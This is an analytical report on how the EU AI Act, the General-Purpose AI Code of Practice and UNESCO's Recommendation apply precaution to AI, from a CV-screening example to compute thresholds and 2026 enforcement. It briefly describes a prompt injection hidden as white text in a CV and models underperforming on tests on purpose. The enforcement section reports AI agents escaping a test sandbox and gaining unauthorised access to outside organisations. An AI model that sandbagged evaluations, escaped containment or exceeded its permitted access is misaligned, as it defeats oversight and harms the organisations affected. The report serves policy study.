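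A system on the list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition, allows this exemption when the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The exemption never applies to profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone.

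The provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name, decides whether the exemption applies. The provider must record its reasoning before the sale, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to an authority on request. The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples of high-risk and exempt systems, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) were still out for comment in May 2026.

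### A CV-screening tool from design to monitoring

Suppose a software company in Lyon is designing a tool that scores job applicants and passes the best to a recruiter. It plans to start selling the tool in 2028, when the high-risk duties will apply. Annex III covers this use, and the company cannot claim the exemption because scoring candidates is profiling. A tool that only converted CVs into a common layout might qualify for the exemption. If the company added a feature that read candidates' emotions from their faces in video interviews, it would probably break the ban on emotion recognition at work.

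Articles 9 to 15 set out the main technical requirements. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows these articles with the latest changes.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the tool's life. The company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the tool learning from past hiring decisions that favoured men. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. It then has to reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Before the sale, it must test the tool against measures and thresholds that it set in advance. The Act gives no numerical threshold, so the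 company might, for instance, require the tool to shortlist equally qualified women at no less than 95% of the rate for men.

Under Article 10, the training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the company must look for biases and correct them. The company may need data on applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, but EU privacy law normally protects such data. Article 4a lets the company use them if nothing else, including synthetic data, would work. It must keep the data secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

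Under Article 11, the company must write technical documentation that shows how the tool meets the requirements, although small firms may use a simpler form. Under Article 12, the tool must keep automatic logs. Under Article 13, the company must give employers instructions that explain the tool's purpose, accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.

Article 14 requires the tool to be designed so that people can oversee it. The recruiter must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse a score, and stop it. They must also have help staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV telling the tool to rank it first, so the company needs defences against inputs designed to mislead the tool.

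The company then carries out a conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the legal requirements before sale. It can assess a CV tool itself, because Article 43 requires only "internal control", with no outside body, for seven of the eight Annex III areas. The eighth, biometrics, may require an independent assessor, but providers can choose internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a legal presumption of compliance. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product. When the Lyon company is satisfied that its tool complies, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool. It must keep its documentation for ten years.

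An employer that uses the tool is a "deployer" and has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the tool and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell workers' representatives and affected workers about the tool, and tell applicants that AI is helping to make decisions about them. Under Article 86, an applicant significantly affected by a decision can ask what part the tool played in it.

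Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. If a public hospital buys the CV tool, Article 27 requires it to set out who could suffer harm and in what way, how people will oversee the tool, and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong. The hospital must send the results to the authority. A supermarket chain that buys the same tool has no such duty, because private companies must do the assessment only if they provide public services, or use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An applicant can suffer the same discrimination from either employer, so this distinction is hard to defend on grounds of risk.

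After the sale, the company must keep collecting evidence of how the tool performs. If it finds that the tool has been unlawfully rejecting older applicants, it must report a serious incident, which the Act defines to include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It generally has at most 15 days to do so. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, according to Article 73 as reproduced in *CHAPTER IX* by the law firm Hannes Snellman. If an authority finds a breach, it can demand corrections, a withdrawal or a recall, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 79*. If the company does too little, the authority can itself restrict or prohibit the system.

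Breaking the high-risk rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For breaking a ban, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. The limit is normally the higher of the two figures, but for small firms it is the lower. If the Lyon company has a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine for breaching its high-risk duties is €120,000. The Digital Omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat larger firms, except when they break a ban.

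The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, would supervise a CV tool that a developer built on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company comply.

Article 50 also requires disclosure, whether or not a system is high-risk. If the CV tool includes a chatbot that answers questions from candidates, the candidates must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose it. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking.

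### How precautionary is the Act?

For high-risk systems, the Act comes close to strong precaution. Its duties apply even if nobody has proved that the Lyon company's tool discriminates. The company has to produce the evidence, and it cannot sell the tool until it has completed the assessment. This supports Eguiluz and Laukyte's view that the Act answers the Collingridge dilemma, because the company must look for bias while the design is still easy to change.

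Article 7 of the Act also lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new law if they are at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission must consider harm that a use has already caused, but also "significant concerns" about likely harm and how easily people could reverse a bad outcome. This last criterion gives weight to irreversibility, much as option value does. However, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas. To cover a danger outside them, the Commission would have to ask Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, to change the Act.

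*Article 82*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, lets an authority act against a high-risk system even if it meets every requirement, provided the authority finds that it still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then make the company remove the risk, and the Commission reviews the measure and decides whether it is justified. For example, an authority could use this power if the CV tool passed every bias test but was found to reject people with an uncommon disability that the tests had missed. The authority need not wait for an injury, but it must establish the risk, so much of the burden of proof returns to the regulator after the sale.

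Other parts of the Act are less precautionary. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition suits the risks of hiring software much better than dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. Article 9 likewise covers only known or reasonably foreseeable risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by providing information.

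The Commission may widen the exemption in Article 6(3) only with "concrete and reliable evidence" that the systems concerned do not pose a significant risk. This protects the public against careless deregulation. But the Commission needs evidence of the same quality to narrow the exemption by removing one of its conditions, even if it suspects that companies are using that condition to exempt dangerous systems. A more precautionary law would let the Commission narrow the exemption on weaker evidence than it needs to widen it.

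Most uses of AI remain outside the high-risk rules, and anyone who opposes one of these uses has to persuade lawmakers to restrict it. The Act also rests mainly on the EU's power to create a single market, while the treaties prescribe the precautionary principle only for environmental policy. This legal basis still allows precaution, since market rules must also protect health and safety, but it helps explain why the Act resembles EU product law so closely.

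Legal scholars disagree about whether the Act is too cautious or not cautious enough. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Margot Kaminski (2023) argues that risk regulation tends to fix a technology so that people can use it, without addressing whether they should use it at all. This criticism fits the CV tool well, because Articles 9 to 15 concern how to build it and, apart from the bans, the Act rarely addresses whether software should judge people. By contrast, Martin Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that lawmakers drew up the risk categories with little empirical evidence and did not properly weigh benefits against risks. His criticism fits the original list better than later additions, because Article 7 requires the Commission to consider the benefits of a use before adding it.

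Sandra Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, criticises the Act's heavy reliance on companies certifying themselves and blames lobbying for it. Self-assessment is still a reasonable approach in some respects, since the EU has long allowed it for many ordinary products, including most toys, and a provider usually knows its system better than an inspector does. Compulsory outside checks would also need many qualified assessors, who have been slow to become available.

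But under self-assessment, the company rather than a regulator weighs a false alarm against a missed harm. The company bears most of the loss from holding back a harmless tool, while rejected applicants bear most of the loss from a harmful one. In the earlier example with weak science and a missed harm 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a regulator who counts everyone's losses stops 98% of harmful systems. If fines and lawsuits expose companies to only a tenth of the harm, companies will treat a missed harm as only 10 times as bad and stop 44%. Society's total losses from errors then rise from 910 to about 2,900 per 1,000 systems. Heavy fines can narrow the gap, but only if companies expect someone to discover their mistakes.

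The Act is therefore strongly precautionary about who must produce the evidence, but much less so about who judges it. Weaker precaution about who judges the evidence may matter less for most of Annex III, because authorities can measure discrimination in hiring or lending afterwards. It matters more where a mistake would stay hidden or be hard to reverse.

### Missing standards and the 2026 delay

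The high-risk duties for Annex III should have started on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them with less than a week to spare. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records, and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation bears the date of 8 July, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The timetable for AI systems is now as follows:

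| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date, including disclosure duties for new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images; marking of output by older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, 16 months late |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, 12 months late |
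| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Standards matter because the Act's wording is general. The Lyon company must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and use "sufficiently representative" data, and a standard can specify what to measure and how. If the company follows a harmonised standard, Article 40 presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to overcome that presumption. Without a harmonised standard, the company must interpret the wording itself, and the authority may disagree.

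Missing standards also affect providers unequally. If no harmonised standard or official substitute exists, the maker of a face-recognition system listed in Annex III must use an outside assessor. The maker of a CV-screening tool still assesses itself, even though it has only the Act's general wording to measure against.

Starting on time would therefore have meant costs for uncertain gains. Companies might have paid for compliance work and then had to redo it once the standards arrived, while many countries had nobody ready to check the results. Another possible response was for the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which Article 41 allows if the standards bodies miss their deadline and the Commission expects no standard within a reasonable time. Following these specifications gives the same presumption of compliance as following the standards. Writing good ones would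 also have taken time, so they might have shortened the delay rather than avoided it.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Omnibus changes as cosmetic, which is largely fair for the high-risk requirements. Articles 9 to 15, self-assessment and the Annex III areas remain almost unchanged, and most of the simplification consists of shorter forms, combined procedures and relief for smaller firms. Providers who claim the Article 6(3) exemption must still register, but with less information. Some changes do affect companies' duties. Companies previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now they need only take measures to support that understanding.

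The delay matters to the people these systems judge, partly because of a rule about older systems. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The European Union also clarified in the Omnibus that one lawful sale protects later copies of the same type and model. If the Lyon company brought its launch forward to November 2027, it could sell the same tool for years without meeting Articles 9 to 15. Postponing the duties gave companies 16 more months to qualify for this exemption and a reason to launch sooner. Frequent software updates will end the exemption for some tools, but much depends on which changes authorities consider significant.

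The lack of standards is a much better reason for a later start than for this lasting exemption. Lawmakers could have given existing systems a few extra years and then required them all to comply. They gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030, but set no such deadline for a private employer's old CV tool.

Authorities cannot enforce the high-risk duties before December 2027. Until then, they can enforce only the parts of the Act already in force, such as the bans and the disclosure duties. If a biased CV-screening tool rejects a job applicant in the meantime, the applicant has to rely on older anti-discrimination laws and on data protection law, usually without the documentation and logs that the Act would have required the provider and employer to keep.

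## How does the EU regulate general-purpose models whose dangers are uncertain?

The Lyon company can list the ways its CV tool might go wrong because the tool does only one thing. Suppose the tool runs on a language model rented from a larger developer. Other customers use the same model to write software, tutor children or answer questions about chemistry, and the developer cannot predict every use.

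The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on a system's intended use, so they fit general-purpose models badly. If the developer names no particular use, the rules do not apply to the model. If every possible use counted, the developer would have to prepare for hiring, credit, policing and every other listed high-risk use at once. The rules would still miss the worst dangers, such as help with making nerve gas, because no developer markets a model for those purposes. The companies that build products on the model cannot do the safety work alone, since they usually have not seen its training data and cannot retrain it.

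The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added them during the negotiations, which the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made more urgent. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, requires "significant generality" but gives no figure. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), Commission guidelines add a rough indicator that a model is general-purpose if its training used at least 10²³ arithmetical operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A weather model falls outside the definition, however large it is, because it does only one thing.

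The duties that the EU places on every provider of a general-purpose model are disclosure rules, the mildest form of precaution. Providers must document the model for the authorities, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are mostly exempt from the first two duties.

### The compute threshold

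The Act imposes stricter duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which it defines as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The models' effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society need only be "reasonably foreseeable". Providers must test these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

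Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just cross the threshold. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about a month to train it.

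Lawmakers chose training computation as a proxy for danger because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and because a developer knows the figure before training ends. Tests of what a model can do come later, and a model may perform worse in a test than it could.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Under Article 52, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by submitting evidence with the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For instance, it might show that an inefficient training run produced a model far behind the best ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply.

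For models below the threshold, the burden of proof is on the Commission. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. They also include reach, and the law presumes a large effect on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

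Many critics consider compute a poor proxy for danger. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists three developments that make it less reliable: more efficient training, reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. A distilled model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would use about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the threshold, and might still inherit dangerous knowledge. The Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic training text, but it does not obviously count the much larger amount used to train the original model.

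A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time, in two ways. Better training methods give models below the threshold abilities that once required far more computation, so the regulator misses more harms. There are also more false alarms, because cheaper chips let ordinary models cross the threshold while the most advanced models move further beyond it. Lawmakers foresaw this, and Recital 111 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with tests of capability. The Commission has the power to do both, but the figure was still 10²⁵ in the text of July 2026.

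The compute threshold is easier to defend as a reason to examine a model than as a measure of its danger. A model that crosses it is not banned, but its provider must test it. Testing is justified at a much lower chance of harm than a ban, so a crude proxy is good enough. This is a much better defence of the threshold's false alarms than of the harms it misses. A dangerous model below the threshold gets no special scrutiny until someone notices it, so the rule depends heavily on the Commission being alert to such models.

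### From identifying risks to reporting them

The Act's wording on systemic risk is brief, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 fills in the detail. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Independent experts wrote the chapter, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues published it in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

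A developer that signs the Code and starts training a model that will cross the threshold must first write a framework describing how it will judge and manage risks. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy. During training, it runs quick automated tests at points chosen in advance. Before release, it completes the full process of judging and managing the model's risks.

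The developer first identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or privacy. For each risk it writes scenarios, such as a criminal with little training using the model to shut down a hospital's network.

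The developer then analyses each risk by studying past incidents, research and forecasts, and by testing the model itself. Testers must try to draw out the model's full ability, at least as well as a likely attacker could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They also need a version with as few safeguards as possible, since an attacker may find a way around them. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate testing period for most risks. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed or an early search finds nobody qualified. Finally, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, which it can express with a word such as "moderate".

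The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, it might set the first tier at helping a beginner carry out known attacks, and the second at breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It must add a safety margin, because the tests may have understated the model's ability or the safeguards may fail.

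If the risk is too high, the developer has to reduce it. It could filter requests, train the model to refuse dangerous ones, or open the model only to vetted customers. It must also secure the model's weights, at a minimum against outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. Then it repeats the whole assessment. It may release the model, develop it further or use it internally only when the remaining risk is acceptable.

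By the release date, the developer must give the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report includes test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check the developer's interpretation. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim report by the release date and the full report up to 15 business days later. The developer generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if something undermines its reasoning. If a model is involved in a serious incident, the developer has two days to file a first report for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most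 other serious harm.

### The Precautionary Principle in the Code

In recital (g) of the chapter, the signatories recognise the "important role" of the Precautionary Principle, particularly for systemic risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". Under the recital, developers should therefore extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks.

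Three successive models from the Berlin developer might complete 20%, 40% and 60% of a set of hacking tasks without any of them breaking into a well-defended network. A developer that extrapolates from these results has to treat such a break-in as a risk now, whereas one that waited for proof would plan for it only after a model had done it. Extrapolating also helps the rule meet the EU courts' objection to purely hypothetical risks, because a measured trend is evidence, though imperfect. It will still miss an ability that appears suddenly.

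The chapter's commitments apply this reasoning by requiring the developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, such as a 30% chance by the end of 2027, and the developer must explain its assumptions. It must also describe in advance the safeguards each tier would require. If it can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, it must act before that happens. These forecasts ease the Collingridge dilemma a little, because they give the developer some chance to prepare while changes are still easy to make.

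The full assessment before release applies precaution most directly. The developer has to justify going ahead, which resembles strong precaution. But the developer doesn't need anyone's permission, so the rule is much weaker than the licensing of medicines. The AI Office may receive the report on the day the model goes on sale and can intervene afterwards.

Other recitals, by contrast, limit the burden on developers. Recital (c) makes the depth of assessments and paperwork proportionate to the risk, and lets developers reuse earlier assessments that still apply. Recital (f) encourages targeted safeguards, such as ones that limit help with biological weapons without unduly harming useful biomedical work. It also supports recognising more efficient methods that are at least as safe. This is a mild form of the innovation principle. All these recitals guide the reading of the commitments, but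 none of them alone requires a developer to hold back a particular model.

### Signatories and missing standards

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, but they must show by other means that they comply, and they give up the lighter paperwork and greater legal certainty that the Commission offers signatories.

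The Code matters so much partly because no harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists. It protects companies less than such a standard would, because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its own text. A signatory could therefore do everything in the chapter and still be found to have broken the Act. This may be reasonable for fast-changing models, since officials can demand more when a method turns out to be inadequate, but companies cannot be sure how much testing is enough.

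### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, a date the Digital Omnibus left unchanged. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models or have experts test them, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and a company can also be fined for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. Before ordering changes, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

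The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one. Cornelißen relays a report that most of these companies were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

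By then the AI Office had a much more urgent case. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

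The EU could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, although the decision may be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

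Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It regulates models on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on sale. A company could therefore argue that a model which escapes during internal testing is still a research model. The Commission can reply that a provider must notify it as soon as the provider knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be well before release, and that signatories of the Code promise to manage risks during development too. These are good answers, but they are weaker for a model that its developer never intends to sell. This is a serious gap in a precautionary law, because a model that can escape during testing can do harm before it goes on sale.

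The AI Office is also small for the job. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

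Under the Code, the developer writes the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own model passes. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. A developer with close competitors has an obvious reason to set the tier that would stop a release just above what its next model can do. The rule that one tier must be higher than the model can reach does not prevent this, because the developer can always add a higher tier.

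Defenders of the Code can reply that nobody yet knows where the limits should be. If officials had fixed them in 2025, they might have chosen tests that soon became outdated as models improved, and companies would have kept passing those tests. Developers know their models best, and they must justify their criteria to an office that can run its own tests and overrule them. The outside evaluators must also be financially independent of the developer.

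This is a good argument for letting developers propose how to measure a risk, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much of it the public should bear. The AI Office could set a minimum standard for the gravest risks, such as a common description of the help with biological weapons that no released model may give, and still let developers choose the tests. Until it does, the public's protection depends on how often officials check the companies' claims. The signatories of the open letter want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

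OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a Code that lists sandboxes, or isolated environments, among the measures to keep models from escaping. Signatories may substitute another measure that achieves the same purpose, so a failed sandbox does not by itself prove a breach. The AI Office would have to establish what each company knew about its models' abilities, which safeguards it considered sufficient, and whether it had good reason to think so.

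## What does UNESCO's Recommendation ask of governments, and what has it changed?

In November 2021, 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It contains four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy. Governments are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through laws or other measures that fit their constitutions. Many states insisted on this during the negotiations, according to Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI*. A government that ignores the Recommendation therefore breaks no law, and UNESCO cannot fine it as the EU can fine a company that breaks the AI Act.

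The Recommendation covers more than the AI Act. It applies to the whole life of an AI system, from research and design through financing and use to disassembly. It therefore covers a model that escapes during internal testing, and it is doubtful that the AI Act does, but UNESCO can only give advice about such a case. UNESCO adopted the text a year before ChatGPT was released, and it has no specific provisions on AI-assisted weapons or loss of control. Its closest provision calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety".

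### Precaution in the text

Paragraph 25 contains the Recommendation's broadest precautionary rule. Wherever harm to people, human rights, society or the environment is possible, there should be a risk assessment and measures to "preclude the occurrence of such harm". Unlike the Rio Declaration, the paragraph applies even if the possible harm is neither serious nor irreversible, which brings its threshold closer to that of the Wingspread Statement. It also does not require the measures to be cost-effective. Read literally, it would require preventing even minor harm from a translation app's mistakes, and it does not say who should do this. But the preamble says that addressing risks should not hamper innovation, and paragraph 56 says that certification schemes should not overburden small firms.

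Paragraph 25 also applies proportionality, unusually, to the people who build and use AI, who must not do more than a legitimate aim requires. The European Commission's guidance of 2000 used the principle to restrain regulators. Under paragraph 25, a school that can take attendance with a paper register would need a good reason to scan pupils' faces instead.

Paragraph 26 builds on this by requiring a justification for using AI at all. The method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights, suit the context and have rigorous scientific foundations. Under paragraph 57, public authorities should likewise assess whether AI is appropriate for a task before using it, and prohibit any use that would violate their human rights obligations. Margot Kaminski criticises risk regulation for fixing a technology without addressing whether people should use it. Because of these provisions,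 her criticism applies much less to the Recommendation than to the AI Act.

Under paragraph 26, a human should make the final determination when a decision is hard to reverse or may involve life and death. This safeguard helps only if the person has the time and knowledge to disagree with the machine, and automation bias makes people less likely to disagree. Under paragraph 36, which is slightly looser, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI "as a rule". This leaves room for exceptions such as automatic emergency brakes, which have to act faster than a driver can.

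Paragraph 26 also opposes the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Unlike the EU's narrower bans on similar practices, it allows no exceptions. However, it defines neither term and sets no penalty for violations.

The Recommendation mentions precaution by name in two passages, both about the environment. Paragraph 18 lists it among the existing environmental practices that everyone involved with AI must follow, so it adds no new duty. The words "precautionary principle" occur only in paragraph 86, in the policy area on environment and ecosystems. That paragraph says governments should ensure that developers and users favour AI methods that use energy and data efficiently. It also calls for evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that its safeguards can help justify its use. Without such evidence, "the precautionary principle must be favoured", and if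 the damage to the environment is disproportionate, "AI should not be used".

On a narrow reading, this rule covers only AI's effects on the environment, as its position in the text suggests. On a broad reading, it covers every AI application, because the sentence about evidence does not mention the environment. The broad reading would be very demanding, since the Lyon company would have to show that its CV tool picks better employees, as a drug maker has to show that a medicine works. Paragraph 140 gives this reading some support, because it requires the Recommendation to be understood as a whole. But the narrow reading is more natural, and a government would struggle to justify a general duty with one sentence from a chapter on ecosystems. Under either reading, to "favour" the principle could mean a ban, a delay or closer monitoring.

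### The 2005 definition

UNESCO already had a definition of the precautionary principle that would have helped. In March 2005, its World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), an advisory body, adopted an expert report on the principle in Bangkok. The experts wanted to clarify a multitude of competing definitions, according to NUSAP net, a website about scientific uncertainty. Under their own definition, quoted in the New World Encyclopedia, when human activities could cause "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain", people must act "to avoid or diminish that harm".

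The report counts harm as morally unacceptable if it threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or disregards the human rights of those affected. Because this definition covers how a harm comes about as well as its size, it suits AI better than the Rio wording. A welfare algorithm, for example, can violate people's rights without causing anything like an environmental disaster. The definition is also more workable than paragraph 25, because "scientifically plausible" excludes far-fetched scenarios, as the EU courts do, and "diminish" allows for harms that people cannot completely prevent. Its weakness is the word "morally", because governments disagree about what is acceptable.

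COMEST also wrote the 2019 preliminary study on AI ethics that the Recommendation cites, so the definition was readily available. Without it, a minister who reads paragraph 86 cannot tell which version of the precautionary principle to favour. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) had already noted that the European Commission, UNESCO and the European Environment Agency each had their own definition.

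### A questionnaire for countries and another for systems

In December 2022 UNESCO launched two tools to help governments put the Recommendation into practice. The *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) examines a whole country under five headings: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. Some questions require statistics, such as spending on research, while others require a description, such as whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them. The question closest to precaution is whether the national AI strategy requires an impact assessment before anyone deploys AI in certain fields.

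An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. The assessment leads to a country report and a roadmap of suggested reforms. UNESCO does not rank the countries, and governments are free to ignore the roadmap.

The readiness assessment measures a country's ability to govern AI, so many of its findings have little to do with AI itself. UNESCO (2025) reports that 17% of people in rural Kenya have an internet connection, compared with 44% in cities, and that Indonesia spends only 0.2% of its GDP on research and development. Such gaps matter for precaution because a regulator without engineers cannot interpret a developer's test results, and so has trouble telling harmful systems from harmless ones even when the tests are good.

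The second tool, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), covers a single AI system. It is mainly for officials who buy AI, though companies can use it too. Suppose a city wants software that picks out welfare claims for fraud checks. The city's purchasing team first describes the system, including who will use it and whether claimants can challenge the result. At the screening stage, the team must then establish that the software will not serve social scoring or mass surveillance, and that AI is a proportionate way to find fraud. If a few simple rules would work as well, the project should not proceed in its present form.

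The team then works through the Recommendation's principles, such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. For each one, it records the safeguards in place and the good and bad effects it expects. The team probably can't answer questions about training data itself, so it can send them to the bidders and use the replies to choose a bidder. It can also write safeguards into the contract. Once the system is running, the team should revisit its answers regularly.

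Precaution makes sense at this stage because the city has far more power over a supplier before it signs a contract than after its staff depend on the software. But the officials who fill in the form may be the ones who want the system, and no outside authority has to approve their answers. UNESCO encourages public bodies to publish the completed assessment but does not require it.

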